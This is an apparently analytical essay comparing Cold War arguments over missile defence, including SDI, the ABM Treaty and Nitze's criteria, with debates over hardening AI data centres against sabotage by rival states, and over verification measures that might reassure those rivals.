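In the 1980s the Soviet Union had the same kind of doubt about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, which newspapers called Star Wars. President Reagan described it as protection, while Soviet leaders described it as preparation for a nuclear attack. Because historians have read some of the Soviet government's own papers on SDI, this dispute is probably the best evidence of how a great power reacts when a rival starts to protect itself.

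### Why the superpowers limited their defences

By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack, and both governments thought this made an attack less likely. A defence against missiles could upset that balance, because even a modest one is far more useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 5,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 500. If the country fires them all, 4,500 get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads on the ground, the country has only 500 left to fire back, and the rival can stop them all.

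In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty. In its preamble the two governments said that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised not to defend its whole territory, but could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that these limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

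The talks had stalled over what to limit. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the Soviet Union wanted to discuss only defences, while the United States insisted on at least starting to limit offensive missiles. The two countries signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons the same day as the treaty.

### How Moscow read Reagan's speech

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced on television that he wanted a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech*, about 80 percent of the speech was about the need to rearm against the Soviet threat, and missile defence came only at the end. Anyone in Moscow who listened to the whole speech heard plans for both more weapons and a shield.

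Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days. *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* (BMD stands for ballistic missile defence) quotes him as saying that the United States was still building up its offensive missiles to gain the ability to strike first. In those conditions, he argued, a defence that could stop Soviet retaliation was "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Hartman, the American ambassador, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov's tone was the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time, and that Andropov had not repeated an earlier claim by the Soviet news agency that the plan would break the ABM Treaty.

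Andropov's fear was less far-fetched than it sounded in Washington. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the United States was modernising its nuclear forces and was about to put missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences. They judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in those defences against a full American attack, but would value them against retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

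Soviet scientists did not think SDI would work well, but it still worried them. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, said in 1984 that such a system would always let many missiles through and would cost more to build than to defeat. He thought its owners might understand this and try a first strike, when the shield would be most useful. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, thought it would be even worse if both countries had space-based defences, because each could hope to gain by striking first.

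Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, explained on television in January 1985 why American promises weren't enough. American officials had told him they had no intention of attacking. He said this meant the Soviet Union "must rely on your conscience", and he asked whether they would accept such a promise if the positions were reversed.

### How Washington answered

In May 1985 Reagan signed a secret directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985), on how officials should talk about SDI. They were to stress that the United States did not seek superiority and that SDI was only research, which would stay within the ABM Treaty. If the research succeeded, the government would negotiate with Moscow over how both countries could gradually rely more on defences, but the Soviet Union would have no veto. Reagan repeatedly described these defences as ones that "threaten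 no one".

In the same directive, Reagan treated Soviet defences as a serious threat, much as Andropov saw SDI. He listed the interceptors around Moscow, the air-defence network, the hardening of important installations and the deep bunkers for Soviet leaders. He thought the interceptors, air defences and radars could become the foundation of a "decisive advantage".

Each leader judged his own country's protection by its purpose and his rival's by what it would make possible. An American president who says that a fortified AI project threatens no one can expect rivals to judge it by what it would make possible. Hendrycks and Khoja predict, for example, that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

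### What SDI changed in Moscow

Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, to reconstruct the Soviet response to SDI. The government did little at first. The defence industry was keener to respond than the politicians, because SDI gave it a reason to ask for money. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on ground-based and space-based defences, made up mostly of projects that predated SDI.

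A Soviet commission under Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In October 1986 Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, in Reykjavik, Iceland. Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the meeting, the Soviet leadership asked the armed forces and the defence industry for ways to defeat an American shield.

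By July 1987 the Soviet Union had a plan to counter SDI. It included engines that would burn for a shorter time, heat-absorbing coatings, missiles that rotated in flight so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and anti-satellite weapons. Most of this was fairly cheap, used proven technology, and could be added when the missiles were next replaced. Soviet leaders then felt safe enough to stop making limits on SDI a condition for other agreements, and they signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles that year. They never put most of the countermeasures into service.

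Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder, did not noticeably strain the Soviet economy, and prompted work on better offensive missiles. Other writers he cites argue that SDI helped end the Cold War by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not win a technological race. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents show little sign that the Soviet state was spending ruinously because of SDI. They are good evidence of what the government approved and when, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately feared.

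American promises seem to have done little to calm Soviet leaders. Their alarm faded after Soviet engineers showed them how to get past the missile defences. This complicates efforts to make training sites safe from a great power, because a rival may tolerate protection it knows how to defeat but stay alarmed for much longer by protection it can't defeat.

SDI also strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted a larger Soviet programme. Heavy protection around American AI projects could likewise strengthen Chinese officials who want a state-run race. Yet the Soviet Union never attacked SDI's laboratories. It had thousands of missiles and many years to improve them, so it could wait. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence within months, and had no countermeasure except sabotage, would be under far more pressure to attack.

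### Nitze's tests

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan and his secretary of state on arms control, set three conditions for a missile defence to be worth building. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding enough weapons to overcome it.

Reagan adopted the second and third conditions in his directive on SDI, mainly because of how the Soviet Union might respond. An enemy that could destroy the defence would be tempted to strike it first in a crisis. And if missiles were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, the Soviet Union would build more missiles.

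Supporters of SDI suspected that the conditions were meant to kill the programme, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said so. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, quotes both Graham and General William Burns, who replied that the conditions would only have stopped a hasty deployment. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), sees them as a clever manoeuvre by officials who wanted a deal with Moscow, since the ambitious defences that hawks favoured could not meet them and they were too reasonable for anyone to object to easily.

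The argument over cost was never settled. One Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the programme, argued in *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* that countermeasures would probably cost more and work less well than SDI's critics said.

The same three conditions give mixed results for data centres:

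| Protection | Does it work? | Does it survive attack? | Is adding to it cheaper than overcoming it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete shelter for a transformer | Yes, against drones and fragments | Often, for many drone hits | Yes, behind good air defences |
| Patriot missiles against cheap drones | Mostly | Only if the radar and launchers do | No |
| Small interceptor drones | Against slow drones | Probably, since crews can spread them out | About equal, or better |
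| Deep burial | For the chips | The chips may, but the coolers stay exposed | Probably not, while coolers are easy to hit |
| Enough spare sites to absorb losses | Yes, if they can train one model together | Yes, unless they share a weakness | Only if the attacker has few weapons |

Ukrainian shelters illustrate the third condition. One costs about $3 million, and the toughest have survived 20 drone hits, which cost the attacker only $700,000 if every drone gets through. If air defences stop half the drones, the attacker needs 40, at a cost of $1.4 million. If they stop 90 percent, it needs 200, at a cost of $7 million. A shelter that tough costs less than the drones needed to wear it down once air defences stop more than about three-quarters of them. These figures leave out the risk of retaliation, which would matter far more than the price of the weapons in a strike on a great power.

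### Jervis's two questions

The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that a state's efforts to protect itself frighten rivals less when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Each condition may or may not hold, and the table describes the four resulting situations for AI projects.

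| | Rivals can tell protection from a monopoly bid | Rivals can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a project is easier than sabotaging it | Both countries can protect their sites and feel safe | Rivals worry, but gain little by rushing to attack |
| Sabotage is easier than protection | Protection achieves little, but rivals get early warning of a bid | Each country has a reason to attack early |

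The answer to his first question changes over time. A country whose chip factories are intact can replace a lot of lost compute within months, which favours the defender. But a rival that expects to need force has a reason to use it before a bunker is finished, as Ehud Barak argued about Fordow. A deep cavern could take years to build, which would give the rival that long to decide. An owner can build a transformer shelter far faster, and the shelter gives a rival little reason to hurry because the site remains vulnerable in other ways.

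Jervis's second question is harder to answer for AI than it looks. A data centre's walls are plainly defensive, but Soviet leaders objected to missile defence because of the weapons behind it. The chips behind the walls can run a chatbot, search for medicines or design weapons, and satellite images can't show which.

A hardened data centre should also alarm rivals less than a missile shield. SDI threatened missiles that the Soviet Union already relied on for its survival, whereas a bunker in Ohio would leave China's nuclear missiles as effective as before and stop China only from sabotaging whatever was inside. China's reaction would depend on what it expects AI to do. If it agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja that a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, it would see the bunker as protecting the development of something that could weaken its deterrent as a missile shield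 would.

Scholars disagree about whether states can know each other's intentions. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, one school says they never can, while another says a state can reveal its intentions by changing its military posture, an account the article finds incomplete. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* adds that behaviour alone rarely shows what a state wants. Fortifying a site can therefore change a rival's estimate of how likely a state is to attempt a monopoly, but it can't prove whether the state will.

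### Prudence or a monopoly bid

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that an opaque, heavily hardened race would cause panic. They also worry that effective protection could lead countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to prefer preventive war if those countries lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

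They reasonably assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, but China may not interpret a particular fence or bunker as they expect. The Soviet record is suggestive at best, because the Soviet Union was responding to a defence against its own missiles.

The case against reading protection as a sign of a monopoly bid became much stronger in 2026. After the strikes on Amazon and Yandex, a company that left its transformers in the open and kept all its data at one site would look careless. The UAE and the Russian government have both responded with plans to protect data centres. When so many owners have an innocent reason to protect their buildings, protection is much weaker evidence of who is making such a bid.

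A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks there is a one in ten chance that an American project is a monopoly bid, and then learns that its owner is hardening the site. Before 2026, perhaps 80 percent of projects that were bids would have been hardened, but only 5 percent of the others. The chance of a bid would rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64 percent.

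If 90 percent of bids and 60 percent of other projects are hardened after the strikes, the chance is only

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14 percent.

The percentages are guesses, but any analyst who reasons in this way will find that the same wall means less once walls are common.

This argument covers only the protection that an ordinary owner would want. Drone attacks explain nets, shelters, backup copies, jammers and spare transformers, but not 100 metres of rock, which is useful mainly against a power with the heaviest bombs. Dispersal is the easiest measure to explain, because companies already spread out their sites to find electricity. It is also among the most likely to keep a project going after a strike, so a government that wanted protection without alarming rivals might start there.

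### What would alarm a rival

Several features of a project could change how a rival interprets its protection.

| Feature | Innocent explanation | Why a rival might suspect a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Protects trade secrets and hides the site from attackers | The owner may be hiding what the site is for |
| Military control | Only the state can shoot down missiles or vet staff thoroughly | The results may go straight into weapons |
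| Great depth | Lowers the damage in a major war | It mainly protects against great powers |
| Pooling of national compute | Replaces chips lost in an attack | One project gets what it needs to race ahead |
| Speed | Fixes weaknesses quickly after an attack elsewhere | The project may be close to its goal |

Pooling chips is probably the strongest sign of a monopoly bid. In peacetime no company needs nine-tenths of a country's chips to serve its customers, and a government could hardly hide such a disruptive transfer. Pooling would be a much weaker sign after an attack, because a victim not seeking a monopoly would also have good reason to pool its surviving chips.

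Military control is more ambiguous. Better protection brings soldiers and intelligence officers closer to the project whatever its aim. A rival could reasonably distinguish between an army that guards the site and one that decides what to train, but may be unable to tell them apart from outside.

Secrecy caused much of the harm at Fordow. AI companies need some secrecy to prevent theft, but they could keep a model's weights secret while disclosing a data centre's location, power use and operator. Satellites could reveal most of that anyway, so companies would lose little by publishing it, and an undeclared site would then stand out.

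The SL5 Task Force plans to let companies switch on SL5 quickly once they decide they need it. This is a problem because a rival that saw the switch could conclude that the decisive stage had begun. Nitze, by contrast, expected a transition to missile defences to last perhaps decades, with each side adding them "at a measured pace". A company that introduced SL5 in stages, on a published timetable, would give rivals less cause for alarm, but it would also accept the restrictions sooner than it had to.

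### What might reassure one

The ABM Treaty is a useful model because it had to allow each side some defences without allowing either a national shield. It limited the number and position of interceptors, and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inland could also help to run a national missile defence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Reagan cited its location as evidence that it could be used for such a defence.

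Such a clear sign is hard to find in a data centre. Very fast links between distant sites come closest, because a company that only answers customers' questions doesn't need to send a whole model's worth of numbers across the country every few seconds. But ordinary commercial training uses these links too, and methods such as DiLoCo can train models over much slower ones, so a rival would have to look at what the chips were doing.

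Satellites were enough to verify the ABM Treaty. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide its defences, and a joint commission dealt with doubtful cases. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors inside the buildings, but SL5 sites are meant to keep out people from rival countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI-assisted inspections. An AI could, for instance, examine a project's code and report only whether the project kept to the agreed limits. The owner would have to trust that the AI leaked nothing else, and the rival would have to trust that the owner hadn't fooled the AI.

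Limits on training most directly address what a rival fears. In 1972 the superpowers limited their offensive missiles and missile defences together, because limits on one made limits on the other easier to accept. A country could similarly protect its data centres while promising not to begin an intelligence recursion, the step that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. Its rival would then have less reason to worry about being unable to destroy them. The promise would mean little without inspections, for the reason Gromyko gave.

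Partial protection needs no agreement between rivals. An owner could shelter its transformers, keep copies and spare parts, and vet its staff, but build no bunkers and leave the coolers in the open air. Terrorists, accidents and a few drones would then do little lasting harm, while a great power could still shut the site down if it were frightened enough. This comes close to Hendrycks's advice to defend against terrorists before superpowers. It would disappoint people who want to make sabotage by China futile, because the weaknesses that reassure a rival would also leave the site open to Chinese sabotage.

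A notice period for withdrawal may be less useful in an agreement on AI data centres than it was in the ABM Treaty. Either superpower could leave that treaty on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Six months was ample warning because a national missile defence would take many years to build. Computing power at the largest AI site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow by about 80 percent in six months.
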